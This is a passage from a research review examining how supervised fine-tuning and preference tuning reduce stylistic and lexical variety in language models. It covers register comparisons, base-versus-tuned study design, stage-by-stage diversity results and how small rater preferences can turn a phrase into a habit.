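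MMD² responds to both shift and spread, so a high value alone doesn't show which has changed. But some individual results suggest that the registers moved closer together. The models used more ordinary nouns than people did in conversations, stories and instructions, but fewer in academic writing, where people use many. Six of the seven models also made academic writing more narrative than it normally is.

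Nieth and colleagues separately measured how much texts vary within a register by adding up the variances of the features. The models' texts generally varied less than people's in four of the five registers, but more in conversation. Because a feature's variance tends to rise with its average, the models' overuse of some features may have hidden part of the loss of variation.

*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) also found less variation in model text than in human text, in a study of older models and eight kinds of writing. Model style differed between kinds of writing, but human style varied more. One of the study's ten features was text length, which varied about three times as much in human texts as in ChatGPT's, so the result isn't purely about style.

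### One AI register or several?

If all tuned models wrote in one register, it would be hard to tell them apart. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to sort texts into seven sources, the six models and people, using only grammatical and stylistic features. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. The GPT-4o models joined clauses with words like "and" less often than people do, and the Llama models did so more often. The GPT-4o models also overused words like "barely" and "nearly", which the Llama models underused.

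Nieth and colleagues likewise found that models from one family resembled each other and that the Gemma models differed greatly from the rest. Milička and colleagues, by contrast, found that models from the same company usually didn't group together. The two findings are compatible, because Nieth and colleagues mostly compared models of different sizes within one generation, while Milička and colleagues compared several generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and a company's tuning methods can change a lot between generations. Chen and Ren also report distinct conversational styles for ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot in *Does AI Chatbot Have A Conversation Style?*

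The signs of machine authorship also vary between registers. Nieth and colleagues trained one classifier on all five registers together, and it separated human from model text with 88% accuracy, while classifiers for single registers reached 92–99%. If the signs were the same in every register, the combined classifier should have been about as accurate as the others.

Prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT's long system prompt was closer in style to GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. But rewording a prompt doesn't always have a large effect. When Nieth and colleagues tried several versions of their conversation prompt, the distances from human speech changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

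Many tuned models shift in the same direction, overusing nominalisations and participial clauses, but this combination doesn't belong to any one human register. Nominalisations are typical of academic prose, but so are passives, which GPT-4o uses half as often as people do. In Biber's analysis, participial clauses are associated with narrative. Dentella and colleagues likewise found a dimension that separated ChatGPT from both types of human writing and didn't correspond to a familiar contrast between registers. Text at ChatGPT's end of this dimension had many nominalisations and nouns joined by "and", but few adverbs and passives.

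### What register scores add to bundle counts

Register scores can help explain why a group of bundles has become more common. Academic prose is full of noun-based bundles like "the nature of the", so a model that shifts towards noun-heavy grammar will probably use more of them even if it doesn't favour any particular phrase. A researcher could compare the model's bundles with those of human texts that have similar register scores. If "a testament to the" is still far more common in the model's text, the general shift in grammar can't explain it. The scores also help explain why models underuse some phrases. Jiang and Hyland found few bundles like "in my opinion" in ChatGPT's essays, as one would expect from a model that writes less involved prose.

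But register scores barely reflect word choice. "A testament to the" and "a tribute to the" have the same grammar, so a model could replace every "tribute" with "testament" without changing its scores much. The scores also don't show whether a model begins every answer with the same sentence, because they depend on how often features occur, not where. The overuse of "one of the most" that Massaro found would barely change a model's score on any of Biber's dimensions.

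A model's score can also look human because its differences from human writing cancel out. The past tense and present participial clauses both raise the narrative score. Nieth and colleagues found that most of their models used the past tense less than people did and participial clauses more, so the two differences partly offset each other. This may also have happened in Milička and colleagues' corpus, where the narrative dimension was one of the two that models reproduced best. It would be easy to check, because the program that calculates the scores counts each feature first.

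## What is a fair comparison between a base model and its tuned version?

In a fair comparison, the two models differ only in their training. This is hard to arrange, because a tuned model will answer a request like "Explain the tides", while a base model may just add more requests. The outputs would then belong to different registers and contain different bundles, even if tuning had no effect on wording. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) calls its own comparison of a base and a tuned model "confounded twice", because the tuned model was also more competent and was the only one to receive its prompts in a chat format.

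### Giving both models the same prompt

One solution is to have both models continue the same human text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* used this method, but without an extra instruction the tuned models tended to analyse or summarise the text, or answer questions in it. Adding the instruction solved that problem, but then the base and tuned models no longer had identical prompts.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. They took 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum, with 50 human stories for each. They gave the models an idea and the first 20 tokens of one of the stories written for it. Each base model continued this as plain text. Its tuned version did the same in one condition. In another, it received a request to write a story through its chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends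 and the model's answer begins. All five tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models even with identical prompts, and the chat template usually reduced variety further.

The prompt therefore can't explain the whole gap. But this result is about diversity within a prompt, so it doesn't show whether the same phrases recur across ideas. The human openings also prevent us from seeing any stock openings the models would have used.

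Plain continuation also has a drawback, because tuning mostly trains models to answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave base and tuned models the same prompts, then retested the 21 tuned models with questions in each model's own template. A bundle study could do the same and report both sets of results.

### What the chat template adds

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, kept the model fixed and changed only the prompt format. They asked for a random news item 1,024 times. With a plain instruction, the headlines covered sports, health, politics and other topics, but with the full chat template they were overwhelmingly about science. Across five tuned models and nine tasks, the plain instruction produced more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. Replacing the template's special markers with the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" recovered only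 part of the lost variety.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar effect for the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Fourteen models mostly described time as a river or a weaver when used with their templates. Without the templates, they also described it as a mirror, a currency or a shadow. Some of the extra variety in such experiments may come from answers that don't do what the prompt asked, since a tuned model is less likely to follow instructions without its template.

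The template is more than a nuisance, because its markers reduce variety only through training. But that training isn't necessarily preference tuning. Yun and colleagues tested five models, and one of them, the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, had not yet gone through preference tuning. Its template also reduced variety on most tasks.

The best approach is to report results for the base model prompted with plain text, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with its template. Comparing the first two shows how training changed the way the model continues ordinary prose, and comparing the last two shows what the template adds.

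### Temperature, length and cleaning

Temperature can create stock phrases by itself. At temperature *T*, a model chooses an option of probability *p* with the new probability

*p*^(1/T) ÷ Σ *p*^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose one opening has a probability of 30% and seven others have 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the favourite 30% of the time. At 0.6 it does so 47% of the time, and at 0 always.

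Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for their base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature for all models is right for a controlled comparison, but a low temperature makes the base model's output less varied and so probably understates how much variety training removed. A temperature of 1 is a better main setting because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature can greatly affect a single model's results. In the style benchmark by Milička and colleagues, the version of GPT-3.5 that only continues text did very well at 1 and came second to last at 0.

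Low temperatures also cause loops, in which a model repeats a sentence or paragraph, while at a temperature of 1 a model tends to drift from the topic or style of its prompt. A dispersion rule keeps loops off a bundle list, but loops still lower distinct-n. Drift can make a base model's output look varied when the variety comes from a change of register. The study should use the same automatic rule to remove failed texts for every model and report how many it removed from each.

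Output length can also differ greatly. From the same 500 English texts and at the same temperature, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B wrote 451,000 words and the tuned version wrote 828,000. Using all the text could make the base model look more formulaic because its corpus is smaller. If the analyst instead cuts every text to the same length, stock endings need a separate count because the cut can remove them.

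Refusals are rare but repetitive. GPT-3.5 refused to continue 7% of the English texts when it had ChatGPT's long system prompt, and none with the short one. If all 35 refusals contained the same apology, it would occur about 86 times per million words, enough to pass any of the usual cut-offs for lexical bundles. Refusals and preambles like "Certainly!" are real habits of tuned models, so it makes sense to count bundles both with and without them. Human texts may need the same treatment. Peeperkorn and colleagues, for example, removed stories that began with remarks like "This is my first post".

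### Base models that have read chatbots

Recent base models may have learned chatbot phrases from the web before any tuning. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the human baseline, more than any other model in the study, including the tuned ones. Llama 3.1's training data run to the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so the model could have learned the phrase from chatbot text. The essay-style prompts may also have made the phrase more likely.

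A base model whose pretraining data include chatbot text is still the right starting point for measuring what its own tuning changed, but phrases spread by earlier chatbots can look like a natural product of its pretraining. Milička and colleagues therefore value davinci-002, whose training data end in June 2021, and compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of fallout. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave the model's shutdown date as 28 September 2026, so researchers now have to rely on archived text, including about 533,000 English words in AI Brown. That corpus contains no text from a tuned version of davinci-002, so the model can serve only as an extra reference point. Researchers can also use a model with public pretraining data and search the data for the phrase.

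### Variety that consists of errors

A tuned model may be less varied partly because it makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% of the drop in variety remained among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among wrong answers.

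Prose has no answer key, but readers who don't know which model wrote a text could mark it as coherent or incoherent. The analyst could then repeat the bundle count on only the coherent texts. The analyst shouldn't keep only the texts that a judge likes best, because that would select for the preferences under investigation.

### Does the setting explain the stock phrases?

Rohan Mahapatra raises a broader objection in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*. A training corpus contains many kinds of document, but people mostly ask assistants for formal explanations, which contain more headings, lists and phrases like "in conclusion" than the average document. Even a model that had learned every kind of document perfectly would therefore seem to overuse them. Mahapatra calls this context shift and concludes that tuning is not the cause of the "AI voice".

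The argument is sound as far as it goes, and simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose explanations make up a share *w* of the human corpus, and a feature occurs at rate *a* in explanations and rate *b* elsewhere. A perfect imitator that writes only explanations would have a ratio to the whole corpus of

ratio = *a* ÷ (*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*)

A phrase's rate in explanations can be at most 1 ÷ *w* times its rate in the whole corpus, where *w* is the share of the corpus that is explanations. It reaches that limit when the phrase never occurs outside explanations. If explanations are 5% of the corpus, the setting alone could make a phrase look up to 20 times too common.

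Mahapatra adds that some features, once used, are more likely to appear again in the same text. For example, a text with one heading is likely to get more. Counting how many texts contain a feature, instead of how many times it occurs, removes most of this effect.

The evidence that tuning adds nothing is much weaker. Mahapatra counted 24 features in 1,000 answers from each model and divided each rate by the human baseline. These are the average ratios for four pairs of models:

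| | Base | Tuned | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, and Mahapatra takes this to mean that tuning doesn't increase the divergence from human text. But a high *p* can also mean that the test had little chance of detecting an increase. The paper doesn't name the test. If it was a paired t-test across the 24 features, it could not have detected a change in a single feature, however large. Suppose tuning raises one feature's ratio by *d* and leaves the other 23 alone. Then

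average change = *d* ÷ 24

standard error = *d* ÷ 24

t = average change ÷ standard error = 1

The size of the change cancels out, so *p* is about 0.33 whether *d* is 2 or 2,000. The OLMo pair comes close to this case. The tuned model's ratio for headings is 2,097, which alone contributes 87 of the 104.6.

That ratio depends heavily on the comparison corpus. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with a sample of Dolma, their training corpus, and most of the other models with a sample of the Pile, an older collection. Headings are about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the Pile sample, perhaps because Dolma's makers removed more formatting. Measured against the Pile sample, the same model would use headings only about 2.6 times as often, and its average ratio would fall to about 17.

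Treating each pair as a single observation doesn't help, because there are only four. Even if all four had risen, a two-sided sign test, which considers only the direction of each change, would give *p* = 0.125. Averaging the changes on a logarithmic scale gives a rise of about threefold, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly half to 17 times. The data are compatible with a large increase, no change or a moderate decrease. The paper also reports a "mean" *p* of 0.47, but averaging the four *p*-values doesn't test anything.

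Two features of the design weaken the comparison further. The Mistral comparison uses version 0.3 of the base model but version 0.2 of the tuned one, so they aren't a true before-and-after pair. The 1,000 answers also come from only 15 prompts, about 67 answers per prompt. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, all 1,000 would carry about as much information as 70 independent answers.

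All 15 prompts are for expository writing, such as an analysis of remote work, so the study can't show what happens when the setting changes. Both models in a pair received the same prompts, so context shift can't easily explain a difference between them unless they responded to the prompts as different tasks. For example, the tuned model might write an essay while the base model writes more essay questions.

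Context shift remains a serious problem for any study that compares chatbot answers with a general human corpus. The best evidence that it doesn't explain the whole difference is the phrase "a testament to the". All the models in AI Brown continued the same texts, but only the tuned models used it often. This isn't conclusive, because only the tuned models were instructed to write at least five thousand words, which may have encouraged padding.

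### A protocol for a bundle study

A study could deal with most of these problems as follows. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. Choose one open model with a checkpoint for every stage. OLMo 2 7B is suitable because its developers released the base model and checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Olmo 3 Instruct is less suitable because its SFT started from the SFT checkpoint of a separate reasoning model. If possible, repeat the study with a second family.
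2. Collect 2,000 human texts from before ChatGPT, 400 from each of five registers. One register should consist of long answers to questions, the closest human equivalent of an assistant's work. Use the first 500 words of each text as the prompt and the next 500 as the human baseline.
3. Have every checkpoint continue the plain text once at temperature 1. Give the tuned checkpoints the same text again in their chat template, with a short request to continue it. To catch stock openings, run the question register again with only the questions.
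4. Record refusals and preambles, then remove them. Keep exactly 500 words of each continuation, which gives a million words per condition. If any checkpoint loops or stops early, drop that prompt for all checkpoints and for the human texts, and add another from the same register.
5. Use half of the prompts to draw up a list of four-word bundles from all sources together, with a minimum number of prompts for each bundle. Count them in the other half. Otherwise, some phrases will look overused only because chance made them frequent enough to get onto the list.
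6. For each register and checkpoint, calculate bundle coverage and the effective number of bundles.
7. Draw prompts at random with replacement several thousand times, keeping all the texts for a prompt together, and recalculate the differences each time. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. The bundle list must stay fixed, because a prompt drawn twice would turn ordinary sequences into new bundles.

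If tuning narrows language, the effective number of bundles should fall after tuning while coverage stays level or rises, given identical prompts and the same register. Before looking at the results, the researchers should choose the smallest fall that would matter, such as 10%. With that threshold, a confidence interval entirely between a 10% fall and a 10% rise would count against the narrowing claim, but a non-significant result with a wide interval would not.

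Other results would count against narrower versions of the claim. If the effective number of bundles fell only during SFT, preference tuning would not be responsible for the fall. If it fell only when the models answered questions, and human answers were just as concentrated on a few bundles, context shift would be the better explanation.

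## At which stage of training does the language narrow?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often reduces variety more than preference tuning does, but preference tuning usually reduces it further. Each stage's share of the loss depends heavily on the training data. Nobody seems to have tracked lexical bundles through every stage, so most of the evidence comes from measures of meaning, style, grammar and opinion.

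Researchers used to suspect that RLHF was the main cause, largely because of a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues. Their RLHF model wrote less varied summaries than their SFT model, especially across responses to the same prompt. But the comparison used the SFT model as its baseline, so it couldn't detect any variety lost between pretraining and the end of SFT.

Later studies attributed the narrowing to different stages for different tasks. Karouzos and colleagues list findings of narrowing from DPO in stories, from SFT in reasoning problems and from the reward step in creative tasks. They argue that such studies overlooked the training data, which can change along with the method.

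### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model along three lines of training that share one base model:

- The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
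- The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO, and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The Think and Instruct lines both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The study covered 13 checkpoints and 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics and stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the results cover only the final answers.

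The table shows how embedding distance, which measures how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, changed at each stage. All figures are percentages of the base model's value. The open-ended rows average results for four tasks that resemble ordinary chatbot use: general instructions, stories, contested questions and real user requests.

| | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
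| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | | | −7 | 93 |
| Think, open-ended tasks | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39 |
| Instruct, open-ended tasks | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33 |

The Think and Instruct models end up with about the same variety, but they lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the SFT data. Two related teachers write in similar ways, so imitating them removed most of the variety during SFT and left little for DPO to remove. Data from more sources left more variety after SFT, and DPO then removed over a third of it.

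On the open-ended tasks, however, the Instruct line also lost far more at SFT than at DPO. Its large average loss at DPO comes mostly from news summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting what a program will output, so the 23% is less relevant to chatbot prose than the 10%. DPO doesn't always narrow the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it increased the Instruct line's variety by 21% of the base value, and RLVR then removed 37%.

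The Instruct figures also omit an earlier step, because SFT for that line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. Average variety fell from 100% to 38% after the first round of SFT, rose to 62% after the second, and fell back to 39% after DPO. So SFT can restore variety as well as reduce it.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers much. It is weak evidence about preference tuning, though, because these models weren't trained on preference pairs. They may also have kept their variety because their prose hardly changed. A language model judge chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's only about half the time, but chose those of the final Think and Instruct models about 97% of the time.

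Writing out the reasoning first could make the final answers more alike. To test this, the researchers made the Think models answer without it, and they concluded that variety didn't recover on any task. Their results support this for most tasks, but summaries seem to be an exception. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the extra variety may come from failed summaries.

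### Fewer meanings, more wordings

The most important result for a study of stock phrases is that wording and meaning often moved in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of wording with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), averaged over sequences of one to five words. These are the results for 16 stories written from the same prompt:

| | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
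| Meaning, Think | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Wording, Think | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Meaning, Instruct | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Wording, Instruct | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The tuned models tell similar stories in different words. In both lines, the final model's answers to the same prompt were more varied in wording than the base model's on ten of the 15 tasks and less varied on the other five. DPO, the preference-tuning stage, increased this variety on 13 tasks in the Think line and 12 in the Instruct line. RLVR, which uses no preference judgments, then reduced it on 12 tasks in the Think line and all 15 in the Instruct line.

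The rise from the base model to SFT is probably exaggerated. The base model's score of 0.23 means that most of the longer word sequences in its stories repeat earlier ones. The stories differ a lot in meaning, so the repetition probably comes from individual stories falling into loops rather than from stories copying one another. Loops are common at the temperature of 0.6 that the researchers used, and the base model scored 0.36 at its recommended settings. Some of the increase at SFT may therefore come from the model looping less.

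The rise at DPO is also less certain than it looks. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from four models in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, at a temperature of 1. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one rose from 48% after SFT to 49% after DPO and 53% after RLVR. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1, it rose from 44% to 50% and then 52%. This measure doesn't correct for length, so longer answers after DPO could explain the increase. The temperature and prompts also differ. So it isn't clear whether DPO makes the wording of answers to one prompt more or less varied.

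Both studies compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so neither result shows whether stock phrases recur across prompts. As the invented fixed-frame model showed, a phrase that appears in every answer also hardly changes a measure like distinct-n, so a small increase in varied wording elsewhere would cancel out its effect.

The loss of variety in meaning doesn't answer the question either, because it can happen even if no wording recurs across prompts. Karouzos and colleagues' design would need little change to test for recurring wording. A researcher could take one of the 16 answers to each prompt, count the bundles in the resulting set, and repeat this for each of the other 15.

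### Is the narrowing already in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues argue that models learn to converge on the same ideas during pretraining and that SFT only reveals and amplifies this. They first measured how similar the answers to each question were after every stage. Subtracting their average similarities from one gives these embedding distances:

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
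| Olmo 3 32B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

They conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT and that the later stages add only modestly to it. But in the Tülu models, DPO removed about a third of the remaining distance, which isn't small. The questions also came from a set known to produce similar answers, and the comparison has no base model, so it can't show how much of the convergence SFT caused.

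The questions with the most uniform answers after SFT were mostly the same after DPO and RLVR, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between successive stages. Preference tuning seems to have made answers more alike across questions in general.

To test the role of SFT directly, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 examples of metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the test topics of time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For most of these topics, the tuned model still used one image especially often, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common image accounted for 39% of the metaphors.

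They then added one example for each test topic and trained the model again:

- When the example used the model's existing favourite image, that image appeared in 48–92% of the new metaphors, depending on the topic.
- When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%.
- When it used an implausible image from food, such as "time is a sandwich", the model didn't adopt it for any topic.

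Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich after seeing the same example five to seven times. Real SFT data contain millions of examples, and a phrase that earlier chatbots favoured could occur thousands of times, so a test with a single example is a poor guide to the effect of that much repetition.

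The experiment also suggests that demonstrations may supply the fixed words of a phrase frame, while pretraining determines which images fill the slot. The training data contained the frame "X is a Y", and 30 examples were enough to teach it, but the river image wasn't in the data. When the researchers used the frame "Like Y, X is" instead, the model still favored similar images, though less strongly. A bundle analysis would detect mainly the fixed words.

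Prompting a base model can produce the same convergence without any tuning. Three base models gave quite varied answers after "Here is a metaphor about time". When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", each model mostly used one image. Llama 3.1 used a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo 3 used a thief in 85% and Qwen3 used a thief in 76%. These preferences can shift with tuning and with the examples in the prompt. Tuned versions of Olmo 3 tended to use a river rather than a thief. Llama used a river 82% of the time when the prompt included well-known metaphors as examples, but only 27% of the time when the examples were less conventional.

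If these base models had chatbot text in their pretraining data, a chatbot's greeting could prompt them to imitate a chatbot. This matters less for images like the river, which were clichés long before chatbots, than it would in a similar test of "a testament to the".

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, suggest a similar mechanism based on the probabilities of individual tokens. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens:

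branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

In one of Yang and Holtzman's examples, the branching factor is 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a tuned one. If these values held for four tokens in a row, the base model would have about 20,700 effective continuations and the tuned model about two. Starting a base model's answer with a word like "Sure" also lowered its branching factor. They therefore suggest that tuning mostly steers a model towards openings that lead to predictable text the base model could already produce.

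They compare base models with finished ones, so their results can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference tuning. The branching factor also depends on everything the model has written so far. A model could give almost all the probability to one next word throughout every answer, yet use different words in each answer, so a low branching factor doesn't necessarily mean that the model repeats stock phrases.

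### Style across stories

A study of fiction provides stronger evidence about preference tuning, because it also compares texts written from different prompts. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a writing workshop and 100 from a self-publishing website. They cut each story at four points and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model finish it, five times from each point. They then converted the texts into style embeddings, which are meant to reflect how a text is written rather than what it is about. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

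| | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in style across stories (people = 1) | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variance among answers to one opening (base = 1) | 1 | 0.83 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Distance from human style (MMD²) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

By far the largest drop across stories comes at SFT, but the comparison isn't fair because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned models also received a chat template and instructions to keep the same style and finish in a given number of words. The base model also seems to have written some very odd prose at the study's high temperature of 1.2. Its continuations averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, compared with 875 words in 56 sentences for the human authors. Its variance was six times that of the human authors, which is not a sensible target for a tuned model.

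The step from SFT to DPO is a much cleaner comparison, because both checkpoints received identical prompts. Variance across stories fell by 42%, and variance among answers to the same opening fell by about half. RLVR changed little. The drops from SFT to DPO are the best evidence that preference tuning makes prose more uniform across prompts as well as within them. The measure doesn't identify phrases, though, so the lost variance could come from similar sentence lengths or punctuation as much as from repeated wording.

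Li and colleagues also measured how unevenly a story moves between topics. Human authors stay with one subject for several sentences and then jump to another, while the models move in more regular steps. Unevenness was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after SFT and 22% below after DPO, so SFT and DPO contributed about equally.

By the end of training, the model wrote all three kinds of fiction in nearly the same style. The largest difference in style between them, measured by MMD², was 0.61 for human authors and 0.01 for the final model. The paper gives this comparison only for people and the final checkpoint, so it doesn't show which stage caused the loss. Still, it shows separate varieties collapsing into one more clearly than most of the register comparisons described earlier.

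### Longer answers and one-sided data

A change in the length of answers can look like a change in how a model writes. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) analysed 707 English dialogues in which language models had replaced one of the two speakers. The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight Llama and Gemma models at 1,901 points in the dialogues. At each point, a program listed the grammatical patterns in the human's last turn, such as an article followed by a noun, and checked which of them the model's reply reused.

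Tuning raised by 56% the odds that a reply would reuse a pattern. But tuned replies contained more grammatical structure and so had more chances to match. Among replies with the same amount of structure, the odds were 40% lower for tuned models. The tuned models also matched turns from unrelated conversations more often. Replacing an unrelated turn with the real one raised the odds of reuse 3.2-fold for the base models and 2.4-fold for the tuned ones. This would fit a model that relies on the same constructions whatever the other person says, though the size of the replies could explain at least part of this result.

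The study can't separate SFT from preference tuning, but the same problem with answer length could easily mislead someone counting stock phrases at each stage. Suppose a model uses a phrase once per thousand words, both before and after DPO. If the uses are independent, about 26% of its 300-word answers will contain the phrase, compared with 45% of its 600-word answers. Training that only made the answers longer would therefore seem to spread the phrase to many more prompts.

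The type of training may matter less than how one-sided the data are. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, favour different actions. In each run, all the training data favoured the same value. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

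All three methods made the favoured value dominant. With SFT, the models chose it on nearly all new questions after only a small part of the first pass through the data. The effect extended to work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

These results are about opinions rather than wording, and ordinary training data are much less one-sided. But they show that SFT can produce a uniform default as readily as preference tuning can, and that a preference learned from one kind of question can spread to others. If habits of wording spread the same way, a phrase that training rewarded in essays could appear in emails and recipes.

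A model with a narrow default can also regain the ability to express the alternatives. As training continued, the models became worse at taking the other side, even when told to. Dierking and colleagues then gave Llama brief extra training in recognising which answer matched which value. Afterwards, Llama could again follow instructions to take either side on more than 90% of new questions, while mostly keeping its default.

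### How much can be charged to preference tuning?

One way to estimate the effect of DPO is to calculate how much of the variety left after SFT it removed:

| | Measure | Removed by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | Meaning, within prompts | 11% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | Meaning, within prompts | 37% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, open-ended tasks | Meaning, within prompts | 22% |
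| Olmo 3, both sizes, 100 questions | Meaning, within prompts | 13–15% |
| Tülu 3, both sizes, 100 questions | Meaning, within prompts | 32–33% |
| Olmo 32B, fiction | Style, within prompts | about 50% |
| Olmo 32B, fiction | Style, across stories | 42% |

These shares come from different embeddings and prompts, so they aren't closely comparable. Still, in every case DPO removed between about a tenth and a half of the variety left after SFT. That is too much to ignore, even though SFT removed more than DPO did in the Olmo 3 study.

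Any such division is partly arbitrary because it depends on the order of training. SFT comes first, so it has the most variety to remove. If DPO came first, it might remove much of the same variety, and SFT might then seem to remove very little. None of these studies applied DPO directly to a base model on ordinary preference data, so they can't show what preference tuning would do alone.

The effects of preference tuning and demonstrations are also hard to separate when other chatbots wrote the demonstrations. GPT-4, one of the sources for Olmo 3 Instruct, had gone through RLHF, so some of the narrowing at Olmo's SFT stage may be an indirect effect of preference tuning. But imitation of other chatbots can't explain every case, because the first model whose language narrowed must have acquired the habit from human text, demonstrations or judgments.

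The evidence about specific wording is thinner. The Mandarin "not X, but Y" study by Peng and colleagues found increases at both SFT and DPO, which fits the pattern for meaning and style. The counts of "rather than" in Tülu 3 begin after SFT, so they can't show the effect of SFT itself. Mahapatra found no significant effect of tuning, but that result doesn't rule out a large one. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in model stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. This is evidence that preferences contribute directly, but it concerns content more than phrasing.

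A better test would vary only the demonstrations. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers written by people and another copy on a preference-tuned chatbot's answers to the same prompts, then put both copies through the same DPO. If a phrase became common only in the copy trained on chatbot answers, and did so before DPO, it would have come from the demonstrations. If it became common in both copies only after DPO, the preference data would be the more likely source.

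## Why would a slight preference for a phrase become a habit?

Preference tuning can turn a 55% preference for a phrase into near-constant use because a small advantage in reward has an exponential effect on how often the best-scoring model uses the phrase. Training also scores each answer separately, so there is no penalty for repeating a phrase across thousands of answers. However, the exponential effect describes an ideal end point that real training only approaches. A model can also pick up the same habit from demonstrations, without any reward.

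### From votes to rewards

Suppose an assistant can introduce a warning with "keep in mind that" or "it is important to note that", and the two answers are otherwise identical. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn such choices into scores, gives each response a reward *r* so that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) ÷ [exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)]

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If raters choose A with probability *p*, the reward gap is

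*g* = *r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

For a 55% preference, *g* is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. A preference this size can arise even if only one rater in ten always chooses the phrase and the other nine choose at random. In practice, raters often disagree. Slocum and colleagues report that they do so 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, and much of this disagreement may be random.

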